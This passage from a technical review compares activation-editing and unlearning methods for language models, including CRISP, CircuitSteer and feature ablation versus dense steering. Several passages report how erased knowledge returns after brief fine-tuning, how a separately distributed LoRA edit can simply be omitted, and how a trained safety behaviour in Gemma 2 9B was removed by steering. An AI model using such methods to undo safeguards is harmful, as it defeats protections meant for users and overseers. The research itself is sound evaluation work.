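| Llama, unedited | 40.95 | 54.00 | 61.15 | 1.27 | 61.32 |
| Llama, ELM | 30.78 | 53.00 | 58.56 | 0.99 | 58.91 |
| Llama, RMU | 33.70 | 55.00 | 61.15 | 0.68 | 52.47 |
| Llama, CRISP | 29.38 | 53.00 | 58.86 | 1.14 | 61.74 |
| Gemma, unedited | 33.90 | 39.00 | 46.30 | 1.05 | 52.57 |
| Gemma, ELM | 28.87 | 29.00 | 38.71 | 0.76 | 43.33 |
| Gemma, RMU | 28.67 | 36.00 | 44.79 | 0.64 | 44.79 |
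| Gemma, CRISP | 27.26 | 38.00 | 46.26 | 0.81 | 49.02 |

On Gemma, CRISP's overall score is lower than the unedited model's. Before editing, Gemma answered only 33.9% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, about nine points above guessing. It therefore had little cybersecurity knowledge to remove, and the loss of fluency outweighed the gain from removing it. On Llama, the overall score is almost unchanged.

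CRISP still scores higher overall than both other methods, mostly because its text reads better. Across all 200 configurations, the three methods had similar trade-offs between forgetting and retaining computer science knowledge on Llama, and CRISP and RMU were about equal on Gemma. In an appendix test on Harry Potter knowledge, RMU scored higher overall than CRISP on Llama (58.02 against 53.81), but CRISP scored higher on Gemma (49.30 against 41.59).

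### The missing runtime baseline

Ashuach and colleagues never test a runtime clamp. The main table and the Harry Potter table have only RMU and ELM as baselines. The version published at the ACL conference in 2026 has the same comparisons. Clamping CRISP's selected features at runtime, at the same layers, would have shown what the training adds.

A rough comparison across papers gives no sign that training removes more of the targeted knowledge than clamping does. On the same base version of Gemma, CRISP lowered WMDP-bio accuracy to 29.67%, and Khoriaty and colleagues' Clamp Prime lowered it to 29.85% using five features at one layer. The methods' effects on general knowledge and fluency can't be compared, because the two groups tested different MMLU subjects and Khoriaty and colleagues didn't rate fluency across a set of prompts.

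### An independent test

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tested CRISP and RMU on 18 topics, including Harry Potter and the Second World War, in the chat versions of the same two models. On Gemma, CRISP reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the erased topic more than RMU did, to 32.9% compared with 43.4%. On Llama, RMU reduced it more, to 22.8% compared with 36.9% for CRISP.

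The damage to neighbouring topics was much larger on open questions, which the model had to answer in its own words. After CRISP, Gemma answered 41.9% of open questions on similar topics correctly, compared with 70.9% of multiple-choice questions. A control that only added noise to some of the model's token embeddings (the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer) left the open-question score at 78.4%. CRISP therefore probably lowered Gemma's open-question score on related subjects by more than 35 points. RMU's score was similar, at 46.0%. The retention results on WMDP all come from multiple-choice exams, so they could miss a loss of this kind.

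The erased knowledge also comes back easily. After Suslik and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on a few paragraphs about the erased topic, Llama models edited with earlier methods returned to 70–76% accuracy. They attribute part of this to the token embeddings, which CRISP doesn't change. When they also removed topic-related components from the embeddings, the regained accuracy of CRISP and RMU fell by 31–33% on Llama and 16–24% on Gemma. The recovery is a serious problem for CRISP, whose main advantage over a clamp is supposed to be that people with the weights can't get around it. Ashuach and colleagues list resistance to such attacks as an open question.

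### Inspecting and undoing the edit

A runtime clamp is defined by a short list of features and values. A developer who finds that it worsens answers about COVID can delete the pandemic feature from the list and keep the rest. With CRISP, the list of selected features is still readable, but the edit consists of trained weight changes spread over layers 3 to 9, and no part of it corresponds to a single feature. To spare the pandemic feature, the developer has to retrain the model without it on the list, which may change the effect on the other features.

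Anyone who has the LoRA correction as a separate file can undo the whole edit by leaving that file out. For example, the Hugging Face user shirasko distributes *gemma-2-2b-it-crisp-baseball*, a CRISP edit targeting baseball, in this form, so users can still run the original Gemma. To make the edit last, a developer has to merge the correction into the weights and release only the merged model, which achieves little if the original weights are already public.

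The baseball edit also gave a weak result. Accuracy on baseball questions fell from 84% to 40% on the questions used for tuning, but only from 64% to 50% on new ones. Accuracy on similar topics fell from 74% to 58%. After relearning, the baseball score recovered to 62%.

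## One strength shared across aligned layers: CircuitSteer

CRISP retrains the model and so avoids setting a strength for each layer. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) leave the weights unchanged and use a single coefficient, λ, for every edited layer. They argue that one coefficient is enough if the features at different layers point in compatible directions.

The method adds a fixed vector to every token at each edited layer. This isn't clamping, because the vector is the same whether a feature's value is 0 or 10. The results are therefore relevant to how edits at different layers interact, but they don't help in choosing between zeroing and a negative clamp.

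### From linked features to one vector per layer

Saadatinia and colleagues used public autoencoders at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of the base version of Gemma 2 2B, and at layers 3, 8, 16, 24 and 29 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a given prompt, an edge joins a feature at one of these layers to a feature at the next if both conditions hold:

- both features have a value above 1.5
- the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is above 0.10

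Laptev and colleagues' flow graphs need no text, but this rule does. Each edge gets a score:

score = share of target prompts with the edge − share of contrasting prompts with the edge

An edge that appears on 40% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.3. Saadatinia and colleagues drop edges that score 0.05 or less and keep the best 30. At each layer, they average the decoder directions of the n features that belong to a kept edge, and add the result to the residual stream:

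v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

x′ = x + λv

A negative λ pushes the model away from the behaviour. Finding the edges for Gemma takes about 38 seconds with 500 examples. The finished edit is one vector per layer, so no autoencoder runs while the model generates text. This saves compute, but leaves no feature values for deciding when to apply the edit.

A cosine similarity of 0.10 is weak alignment, an angle of about 84 degrees. It is still well above chance, because two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about ±0.02. But at 0.10, a push of 3 along one direction moves the activation by only 0.3 along the other. The rule mainly excludes pairs that are unrelated or would interfere with each other, and it doesn't guarantee that edits reinforce one another.

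Saadatinia and colleagues average the directions so that λ has a consistent effect however many features a layer contributes. This works only if the features within a layer point the same way, which the edge rule doesn't require. Thirty edges on Gemma typically involve about 33 features, or eight per layer. The average of eight directions of length 1 has length 1 if they coincide, but about 0.35 if they are perpendicular to each other. With λ = −3, the push would be 3 in the first case and about 1.1 in the second. Both are small next to an unconditional clamp to −20.

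Fixed additions always stack, whatever the earlier layers have done. Suppose a direction has the amount 6 and each of four edits subtracts 3 from it. Without write-back, the final amount is −6. If the layers between edits restore half of the gap to 6 each time, the amounts after the four edits are 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, and the feature never goes negative. Saadatinia and colleagues say they edit several layers because repeated pushes stop the residual stream from recovering.

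### Toxicity, anger and sycophancy

CircuitSteer was tested on two collections of toxic prompts (RealToxicityPrompts and Jigsaw), on emotional texts where the aim was to suppress anger, and on multiple-choice questions that show sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user states. Each test used 50 prompts that show the behaviour and 50 harmless ones.

The reduction is the fall in the average behaviour score, which runs from 0 to 1. For toxicity and anger, the score is a classifier's probability. For sycophancy, it is the probability the model gives to the answer that agrees with the user. The perplexity ratio is the perplexity of the edited model's output divided by that of the unedited model's. A result counts as valid if this ratio is between 0.01 and 1.5 and the reduction is at least 0.02. For each method, Saadatinia and colleagues report the valid setting with the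 largest reduction.

The table gives reductions, with perplexity ratios in brackets, for CircuitSteer and the best of eight other methods.

| Model and task | CircuitSteer | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.113 (1.32) | ITI, 0.119 (1.12) |
| Gemma, Jigsaw | 0.072 (0.93) | ITI, 0.027 (1.04) |
| Gemma, anger | 0.135 (0.86) | ITI, 0.230 (1.23) |
| Gemma, sycophancy | 0.057 (1.04) | none valid |
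| Llama, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.128 (0.51) | SAE-SSV, 0.125 (0.34) |
| Llama, Jigsaw | 0.034 (0.60) | ITI, 0.077 (0.41) |
| Llama, anger | 0.091 (0.79) | RepE, 0.147 (0.37) |
| Llama, sycophancy | 0.156 (1.37) | ITI, 0.356 (1.03) |

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) shifts the outputs of 20 attention heads. Representation Engineering (RepE) adds directions extracted from contrasting prompts. SAE-SSV steers within a small set of autoencoder features at one layer.

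CircuitSteer has the largest reduction in three of the eight cases. Saadatinia and colleagues instead emphasise that it is the only method with a valid result in all eight, but its result on Llama with Jigsaw isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. ITI fails in three cases, but using it in the other five and leaving the model unedited in those three would give an average reduction of 0.101, slightly more than CircuitSteer's 0.098.

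On Llama's sycophancy questions, even an instruction in the prompt did better than CircuitSteer, with a reduction of 0.202 at a ratio of 1.16. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods for making two Gemma models express a concept, and found that no activation edit beat a good prompt without causing more side effects. Removing a concept may be different, since *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts and fine-tuning were better than activation edits at adding a concept but worse at removing toxicity.

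Reducing sycophancy on Gemma is CircuitSteer's most distinctive success, but the effect is small. A fall of 0.057 in an answer's probability will rarely change which answer the model gives. Saadatinia and colleagues show the five sycophancy examples with the largest reductions, and in at least two of them the model answers "Disagree" both before and after the edit.

The result also depends on the contrasting prompts. With a new set from the same source, the reduction in sycophancy fell from 0.070 to 0.014. With Wikipedia or web text, it fell to zero, because such text doesn't share the multiple-choice format and the score can no longer isolate features for sycophancy. Splitting the original data differently did not weaken the result. The toxicity result was much less sensitive, with reductions from 0.118 to 0.191 across all these sets.

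### Low perplexity and fluent text

Several of CircuitSteer's valid toxicity results on Llama have perplexity ratios far below 1. The ratio is 0.51 in the main comparison, 0.12 in the ablations, and 0.06 to 0.10 in a test that varies the number of layers. If the unedited output has a perplexity of 30, a ratio of 0.1 means the edited output has a perplexity of 3. These low ratios are hard to reconcile with Saadatinia and colleagues' report that CircuitSteer's ratio stays flat and close to 1 for toxicity on both models in their strength sweep.

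Repetitive text can score this low. Macocco and colleagues used a separate language model to compute the perplexity of outputs from prompting, fine-tuning and three kinds of activation edit. One output that repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.29, while the well-formed question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had 50.31. The first is 0.085 times the second, so the repetition would pass as valid if the question were the unedited output.

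Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency, as rated by a language model, was 0. The share of distinct words in the output, which falls when a model repeats itself, correlated with fluency at 0.81. Perplexity could be high for fluent text and low for poor text. The zero correlation was partly due to fine-tuned models that wrote fluent but unusual sentences. Very high perplexity can still reveal damage. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model whose perplexity exceeded 2,400 had begun to insert Chinese tokens.

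Low values are harder to interpret because both good text and repetitive loops can produce them. The same emotion study classifies a drop from 29.8 to 5.0 on the base version of Gemma 2 2B as a clean edit, but attributes low ratios on Gemma 3 to repeated words such as "contentment contentment". *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) also reports surprisingly low perplexity in looping text.

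Saadatinia and colleagues chose their lower limit of 0.01 to exclude repetitive or collapsed text, after checking separate outputs with a language-model judge and by eye. But perplexity is never below 1, so the limit can't exclude anything unless the unedited perplexity is above 100. Gemma's unedited perplexity on harmless prompts is 27.5, which makes the lowest possible ratio 0.036. A model that repeated one token forever would therefore normally pass.

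A less worrying explanation for Llama's low ratios could be that the unedited model wrote a few garbled passages. Suppose the ratio compares average perplexities, and the unedited model writes 99 passages with a perplexity of 20 and one garbled passage with 15,000. Its average is about 170. If the edited model writes 100 passages with a perplexity of 20, the ratio is 0.12 even though typical text hasn't changed. Saadatinia and colleagues use medians elsewhere to limit the influence of such outliers, and medians here would show whether this happened.

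The paper also used GPT-5.4 mini to rate toxicity and fluency at each strength. CircuitSteer kept the text more fluent than adding ordinary activation vectors did, and those vectors reduced toxicity most only where fluency fell sharply. These ratings are better evidence than the perplexity ratios, and they suggest that repetition doesn't fully explain Llama's low ratios. But the comparison covers only toxicity and one family of rival methods, so it doesn't validate the sycophancy results or the comparison with ITI.

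Measuring perplexity on a fixed text avoids the problem, since the model can't make someone else's text more predictable by repeating itself. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) measures it on Wikipedia text while adding a vector at layers 19 to 32. For one direction related to fabrication, perplexity rose from 4.81 to 5.23, 7.28 and 13.85 at strengths of −0.5, −1 and −1.5. Loss rose by 0.08, 0.41 and 1.06, so tripling the strength made the increase about 13 times larger. A coefficient shared by many layers may have only a narrow usable range, which a sweep in steps of 1 could miss.

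Another option is to treat repetition as a failure. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) counts degenerate outputs against a method's success rate and reports the change in perplexity separately.

### Alignment or more layers

Saadatinia and colleagues removed parts of CircuitSteer to find out what makes it work, keeping λ at −3 on Gemma and −1.5 on Llama. The toxicity columns use RealToxicityPrompts, and perplexity ratios are again in brackets.

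| Version | Gemma, toxicity | Gemma, sycophancy | Llama, toxicity | Llama, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.075 (1.06) | 0.054 (1.04) | 0.090 (0.12) | 0.128 (1.49) |
| No alignment rule | 0.088 (0.97) | invalid | 0.073 (0.11) | 0.093 (1.34) |
| Only opposed directions | 0.046 (0.96) | invalid | 0.024 (1.04) | 0.043 (1.25) |
| Random projection as autoencoder | 0.062 (1.01) | invalid | invalid | invalid |
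| One middle layer | 0.057 (0.94) | invalid | 0.090 (0.12) | 0.193 (1.04) |

CircuitSteer concludes that learned features, alignment and multiple layers are all necessary. The table supports this only for sycophancy on Gemma. On Llama, editing one layer reduced sycophancy 50% more than the full method did and barely changed perplexity, while the full method only just stayed below the perplexity ratio limit of 1.5. One layer also beat the full method's best result in the main comparison, which was 0.156 at a perplexity ratio of 1.37. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, since the main result's 95% lower bound is only 0.014 below its estimate. For toxicity on Llama, one layer and five layers gave identical figures.

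The Gemma toxicity column provides very little evidence, because most of its gaps are smaller than the standard error. The reduction varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about 0.20, so an average over 50 prompts has a standard error of about 0.03. Even the random projection achieved 83% of the full method's reduction, though the procedure still selects directions that respond more often to toxic prompts than to harmless ones, so the projection isn't purely random.

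Keeping only opposed directions lowered the toxicity reduction in every valid case, which is reasonable evidence that strong misalignment hurts. The evidence for requiring closer alignment is weaker, because raising the similarity threshold from 0.05 to 0.30 changed the reduction by no more than sampling error would.

The four invalid results for sycophancy on Gemma are also puzzling. Editing one layer disturbs the model in fewer places than editing four with the same coefficient, yet only the one-layer version fails the perplexity test. The ratio may be unstable on this task. Saadatinia and colleagues ran these versions with only one coefficient, so a smaller one might have made some of them valid.

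In another test, they compared CircuitSteer with Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) at the same layers. CAA adds the average difference between activations on target prompts and contrasting prompts, without using an autoencoder. With λ = −3 for both methods, the results on RealToxicityPrompts were:

| Layers edited | CircuitSteer on Gemma | CAA on Gemma | CircuitSteer on Llama | CAA on Llama |
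|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 (0.75) | 0.101 (1.31) | 0.082 (0.06) | 0.100 (0.29) |
| 2 | 0.055 (0.84) | 0.101 (2.67) | 0.087 (0.07) | 0.100 (0.62) |
| 3 | 0.071 (0.97) | 0.101 (3.83) | 0.095 (0.08) | 0.100 (0.70) |
| 4 | 0.086 (0.92) | 0.101 (6.37) | 0.099 (0.10) | 0.100 (0.72) |

Saadatinia and colleagues infer that extra layers help only if their directions are aligned. But CAA reduces toxicity by the same amount at one layer as at four, to three decimal places, probably because one layer removes nearly all the toxicity the classifier can detect. If so, more layers can only add damage. On Gemma, one layer of CAA also reduced toxicity more than four layers of CircuitSteer, at a valid perplexity ratio. On Llama, CAA matched CircuitSteer while keeping perplexity closer to normal.

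The same λ can change activations by different amounts because the two methods' vectors differ in length. CircuitSteer's vectors are averages of decoder directions, so on Gemma their length is at most 1, while CAA's are differences between average activations and can have any length. This undermines another comparison, in which Saadatinia and colleagues count how many of seven coefficients stay within the perplexity limits. For toxicity on Gemma, all seven did for CircuitSteer and two did for CAA, although CAA's largest reduction was about twice CircuitSteer's (0.232 against 0.113). For sycophancy, the counts were four and one. Dividing the CAA vectors by ten would make the change at each λ ten times smaller and would probably raise CAA's counts without changing the method. The sycophancy result still favours CircuitSteer, since CAA did not reduce sycophancy at any valid coefficient, but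 coefficients between 0 and −1 could change that.

Absolute reductions from different tests aren't comparable either. With λ = −3 and the standard 30 edges, CircuitSteer lowers toxicity on Gemma by 0.075 in the ablations, by 0.086 in the layer test and by 0.229 in a test of circuit size.

Saadatinia and colleagues also ran the method on Qwen3.5-27B without retuning how it selects edges. The table gives reductions on RealToxicityPrompts.

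| λ | CircuitSteer | CAA, several layers | CAA, one layer | CircuitSteer's perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.212 | 0.241 | 0.122 | 1.01 |
| −2 | 0.344 | 0.301 | 0.162 | 0.97 |
| −3 | 0.419 | 0.383 | 0.197 | 0.95 |
| −4 | 0.451 | 0.417 | 0.209 | 0.90 |

The method clearly works on a larger model, without the extreme ratios found on Llama. But at λ = −4, applying CAA at several layers instead of one accounts for 86% of CircuitSteer's advantage over one-layer CAA. That gain required no autoencoder features or alignment rule. It may have reduced fluency, which can't be ruled out because Saadatinia and colleagues report no perplexity for CAA here.

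In another group's initial experiments for *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026), editing autoencoder features at one layer gave a better balance between fluency and the strength of an added concept than editing them at several. Editing several layers worked better only in the paper's new architecture, where a bottleneck at each layer cleans up the disturbance from earlier edits. An ordinary transformer has no such bottleneck, so anyone editing several of its layers has to choose directions whose damage doesn't build up across layers.

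### Harmless prompts and exams

CircuitSteer's side effects on harmless prompts were fairly small. With λ = −3 on Gemma, the median perplexity of the output rose 11%, from 27.5 to 30.4. Adding a CAA vector raised it to 41.8 at layer 10 and to 46.0 at layer 15. All three edits lowered the already low toxicity of these outputs to the same level. Repetition usually lowers perplexity, but perplexity rose in every case, so repetition isn't an obvious problem here, although some repetitive outputs could hide damage in others.

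Larger circuits reduce toxicity only slightly more and raise perplexity substantially. On Gemma, keeping 179 edges instead of 30 increased the reduction in toxicity from 0.229 to 0.244 and median perplexity from 35.8 to 45.3.

Saadatinia and colleagues also tested general knowledge with MMLU and arithmetic reasoning with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, again at λ = −3.

| Model and exam | Before | After | Share of ability lost |
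|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MMLU | 0.460 | 0.430 | 14% |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.672 | 0.641 | 7% |
| Gemma, GSM8K | 0.236 | 0.220 | 7% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.800 | 3% |

The last column counts only MMLU accuracy above guessing. GSM8K needs no such correction because it requires a written answer. Gemma lost 0.03 of its 0.21 MMLU advantage over guessing, though Saadatinia and colleagues describe the models' knowledge as essentially preserved. They attribute the MMLU losses to sampling noise but don't give the number of questions. If the losses are real, they are comparable to those from a strong clamp at one layer. On the same base model, Khoriaty and colleagues' Clamp Prime removed about 6% of the MMLU advantage over guessing and Refusal Clamp about 11%, though on different questions and for a different target.

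## Comparing one layer with many at equal effect and equal disturbance

CircuitSteer and Refusal Clamp lowered MMLU scores by similar amounts, but the methods can't be ranked on those losses because CircuitSteer lowered toxicity a little, while Refusal Clamp removed nearly all of the model's advantage on hazardous-biology questions. Comparing two edits with the same target is also misleading if one is stronger. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested feature steering at only one strength and found severe losses of coherence and accuracy, but acknowledges that a weaker edit might have done much less harm.

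Adding layers usually makes an edit stronger, so in comparisons of one layer with many it is especially easy to confuse the effect of more layers with the effect of a stronger edit. *First-Order Steering* (2026) measured how often a model showed the behaviours that steering was meant to produce. Steering at all layers instead of one raised the average from 64.7% to 81.2% on a Qwen model and from 32.0% to 34.3% on a Gemma model, but lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% on a Mistral model. These figures measure only the effect, so even the Qwen result doesn't show that steering at many layers is better for the same disturbance to the model.

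### Two ways of matching

To match by target effect, a researcher sweeps the strength of each edit, finds the strength at which each one removes the same amount of the behaviour, and compares the damage there. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) defines the damage as

cost = accuracy without the edit − accuracy at strength α*

where α* is the strength at which the effect reaches its target. In that work, the target is a fraction (half, if possible) of the largest effect on the same curve. This wouldn't suit a comparison of different clamps. If one clamp removes at most 80% of a behaviour and another at most 40%, half of the maximum is 40% for the first and 20% for the second. The target has to be the same absolute amount.

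To match by perturbation size, the researcher instead chooses strengths that move the activations equally far and compares how much of the behaviour each edit removes. The usual measure is relative:

disturbance = length of the change / length of the original activation

Dividing by the original length matters because activations differ in length between layers. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets its strengths this way, so at any layer a strength of 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as the current activation.

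The two kinds of matching can give opposite rankings. Suppose edit P acts at one layer and edit Q at four, with these invented results:

| Edit | Behaviour removed | Disturbance | Accuracy lost on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, weak | 20% | 0.10 | 1 point |
| P, strong | 60% | 0.20 | 6 points |
| Q, weak | 20% | 0.20 | 0.5 points |
| Q, strong | 60% | 0.40 | 3 points |

A paper that compared weak P with strong Q would find that P loses less accuracy, 1 point instead of 3. At equal removal, Q loses less accuracy at both levels. At an equal disturbance of 0.20, P removes three times as much of the behaviour. A developer who needs 60% removal should choose Q, because users notice lost accuracy but not the size of the disturbance. Matching by disturbance measures how efficiently an edit acts on the part of the activation that controls the behaviour, which is a more theoretical question.

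### Feature ablation and dense steering on Gemma 2 9B

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, used both kinds of matching when they tried to remove a trained safety behaviour from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as a success only if an automated judge found the behaviour gone and the text passed a coherence check.

One method, dense steering, pushes the activation along a single direction. This direction is the difference between the average activations on prompts where the model shows the behaviour and on prompts where it doesn't. The other method ablates autoencoder features at layer 20. Luo and colleagues ranked the features by how closely their decoder directions match the dense direction and removed between 50 and 3,200 of them, so the number removed sets the strength of the ablation.

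Before any matching, ablating 1,600 features disturbed the model less than dense steering at all layers, but it also had less effect. The ablation succeeded on 21.9% of prompts and lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 67.3%, while dense steering succeeded on 31.5% and lowered it to 62.8%. With 3,200 features ablated, only 31% of outputs were coherent and the success rate fell to 9.0%. A person read 30 of the incoherent outputs that the judge had counted as successes and found all of them degenerate, so without the coherence check this setting would have looked far more effective than it was.

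When the methods were matched at success rates of about 10%, 15% and 20%, their success rates differed by at most 1.5 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. This mostly confirms that the matching worked. The exam scores are more informative. At 15%, ablation scored 0.6 points higher than dense steering on MMLU and 2.0 points higher on the GSM8K arithmetic problems. At 20%, it scored 2.2 points lower on MMLU and 4.7 points lower on GSM8K. Neither method is clearly better at mild strengths, and ablation may be worse at stronger ones.

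When ablation and dense steering were matched by disturbance, ablation seemed to do better at first, but the result then reversed. The table shows ablation's success rate minus that of each of three versions of dense steering, in percentage points.

| Disturbance | Minus dense steering at all layers | Minus dense steering at layer 20 | Minus dense steering at layer 20 within the features' span |
|---|---|---|---|
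| about 0.15 | +9.4 | −3.4 | −0.6 |
| about 0.20 | +10.4 | −5.8 | −3.7 |
| about 0.30 | +6.6 | −28.6 | −20.4 |

All of these differences except −0.6 are statistically distinguishable from zero. The last column uses only the part of the dense direction that can be built from the ablated features' decoder directions, which has 68% to 84% of the full direction's length.

The all-layer version was at a disadvantage because it used a coefficient of only 0.05 at each layer to reach a disturbance of 0.15, while the layer-20 version could use 0.16 at a single layer. Total disturbance is also hard to define for a multi-layer edit. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, and 42 pushes of 0.05 would add up to 2.1, so the reported 0.15 can't be a simple sum. Averaging over layers or measuring the net change at the end could each put the same edit in a different row of the table.

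Because ablation was compared with both versions of dense steering, the two versions can also be compared with each other. At a disturbance of about 0.30, ablation succeeded 6.6 points more often than the all-layer version and 28.6 points less often than the layer-20 version, so steering at layer 20 succeeded about 35 points more often than steering along the same behaviour's direction at every layer. A rough comparison of MMLU accuracy also favours the single layer. Ablating 1,600 features lowered accuracy by 3.5 points in one check, and dense steering at layer 20 scored 2.0 points above that ablation. The layer-20 version therefore lost about 1.5 points while succeeding on half the prompts, whereas the all-layer version lost 5.2 points while succeeding on fewer than a third. These numbers come from different runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

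This evidence is about one dense direction and doesn't rule out an advantage for cumulative editing, which worked better than editing a single layer in the feature-flow experiment. But that experiment had no control for total disturbance. Saadatinia and colleagues ran a rival method at CircuitSteer's layers, but they matched the coefficient, not the effect.

The comparison also depends on which single layer is used. Removing 800 features at layer 10 disturbed the activations by 0.41 and succeeded on 7.5% of prompts. Removing the same number at layer 30 disturbed them by 0.23 and succeeded on 29.0%, which is nearly seven times as effective per unit of disturbance. A researcher could therefore make many layers look better than one by choosing a poor single layer as the baseline.

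Luo and colleagues also conclude that ablation removes a behaviour more precisely than steering, but their layer-20 baselines contradict this on Gemma 2 9B. On Llama 3.1 8B, ablation succeeded 30 to 38 points more often than all-layer dense steering at equal disturbance. They didn't run the single-layer baselines on Llama, so this lead could also be an artefact of comparing ablation with all-layer steering. The two methods can't be compared at equal effect on Llama because all-layer dense steering never succeeded on more than 5.7% of prompts, even at a disturbance of 0.77.

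The results on Gemma 2 2B are a reason to be cautious about the clamping studies, since most of them use that model. At equal disturbance, ablation on Gemma 2 2B scored 44 to 50 points lower on GSM8K than dense steering. With 1,600 features, the first judge counted 47.7% of prompts as successes, while a second judge, which checks whether the output carries out the request, counted 0.8%.

### Equal disturbance with unequal output

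Changes of the same length can affect the output a lot or hardly at all, depending on their direction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, measured how much this matters for edits that should be nearly identical. They calculated the values of one group of grammar features in two ways, with the autoencoder's encoder and with a separate fitting procedure. From each set of values they made an edit meant to switch the model between "is" and "are". They then rescaled the second edit to match the first, either in total length or in how far it shifted the model's next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence.

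On 304 new inputs to Llama 3.1 8B, the remaining difference between the two edits averaged 0.181 logits when their lengths were equal and 0.021 when their KL divergences were equal. The first edit changed the preferred answer on 175 inputs. Of these, the second edit failed to do so on 11 with equal lengths and on none with equal KL divergences. Two edits of the same length can therefore have different effects even when they use the same features at the same layer.

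Matching edits by KL divergence partly matches the effect under study, because the measure includes the two answer words. When Zhang and colleagues left those words out, the matched edits still agreed better than unscaled ones on "is" and "are", but worse on a task about "himself" and "herself". On 24 inputs from that second task, matching the length at each token separately gave the closest agreement. The two edits pointed in almost the same direction but divided their length differently among the tokens, a difference that can't be seen in a total over the whole text.

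Edits at many layers also need a control for reconstruction error. Kaneko and colleagues steer at every layer and match methods by the shift in output probabilities, because the same nominal strength shifts the output by different amounts in different methods. Their edited model runs on decoded features at each layer, so reconstruction errors accumulate, and they separate the effect of these errors from the effect of steering. Otherwise, a multi-layer edit can look harmful when much of the harm comes from the reconstruction errors.

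### Small edits in a model that filters its activations

Whether editing many layers works better than editing one may depend on how the model processes the disturbance between edits. That would explain why *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* found, in initial experiments, that steering at several layers beat steering at one only in its new architecture, the ParityTransformer. Its main comparison used the better strategy for each model, steering the ordinary model at layer 12 with strengths of 20 to 75 and the ParityTransformer at every layer with strengths of 2 to 10.

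The ParityTransformer has a bottleneck before each MLP that rewrites the MLP's input as 48 active features, chosen from more than 30,000. The MLP receives nothing else. A steering edit strengthens the intended concept but also makes small unwanted changes in many other directions. In an ordinary transformer, those changes reach later MLPs, and every further edit adds more of them. The bottleneck keeps only the 48 strongest features, so each MLP receives the concept without most of the unwanted changes.

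If this explanation is right, it is also a reason to keep the edits small, because unwanted changes strong enough to enter the top 48 would pass through the bottleneck. Even with small edits, the bottleneck filters only the MLPs' input. The unwanted changes stay in the residual stream, where they can still affect attention and the final output.

The larger ParityTransformer has 24 layers, so strengths of 2 to 10 per layer sum to between 48 and 240. The lower strengths therefore don't mean that the model received less steering in total. The sum isn't comparable with the ordinary edit's 20 to 75, because the ordinary edit adds to the residual stream, while the ParityTransformer edit changes the features that an MLP reads.

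GPT-4o mini rated the outputs on scales from 0 to 2 for 100 concepts, each tried on 30 opening passages. As steering strength increased, the ParityTransformer lost fluency more slowly than the ordinary model, and its concept score peaked at about 0.23, compared with 0.18. If these averages use the full 0 to 2 scale, both peaks are low and neither method strongly affected a typical concept. The advantage could also come from the architecture, because the paper gives no figures for one-layer and multi-layer steering within the same model.

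This test added concepts rather than removing them. Negative clamping would suit the ParityTransformer poorly because a feature's positive and negative values usually stand for unrelated concepts, so clamping it to −20 would usually remove one concept and insert another. Zeroing would avoid that. Training a ParityTransformer costs an estimated 8 to 14 times as much as training an ordinary model of similar ability.

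### One autoencoder for several layers

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, use several layers without editing all of them on each token. They trained one autoencoder on activations from layers 3 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, taking only one layer's activation for each token. They choose the layer with the highest score:

score = (slope of the next token's log-probability with respect to the activation) · (activation)

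This is a first-order estimate of how much the log-probability would fall if the layer's whole activation were zero. An edit changes the token at that layer only.

With the same dictionary size, ScopeSAE produced 5,319 interpretable features, compared with 2,916 for a TopK autoencoder trained on layer 11 alone. GPT-4o rated a sample of ScopeSAE's features at 4.44 out of 5 for interpretability and the TopK features at 4.15.

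To test whether the features could control responses, Zeng and colleagues found some that are more active on helpful responses and some that are more active on harmful ones. They amplified or suppressed each feature by adding or subtracting 10. They call this clamping, but it shifts the feature's value by a fixed amount instead of setting it to a fixed value. GPT-4o then compared the edited response with the original, and the table shows how often it picked the edited one. RouteSAE is another multi-layer method, but it selected layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens.

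| Autoencoder | Helpful features, +10 | Harmful features, −10 | Helpful features, −10 | Harmful features, +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | 62.5% | 62.9% | 35.0% | 35.7% |
| TopK, layer 11 | 26.0% | 40.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% |
| Gated, layer 11 | 44.0% | 40.0% | 38.0% | 52.0% |
| ReLU, layer 11 | 38.0% | 46.0% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| RouteSAE | 46.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 36.0% |

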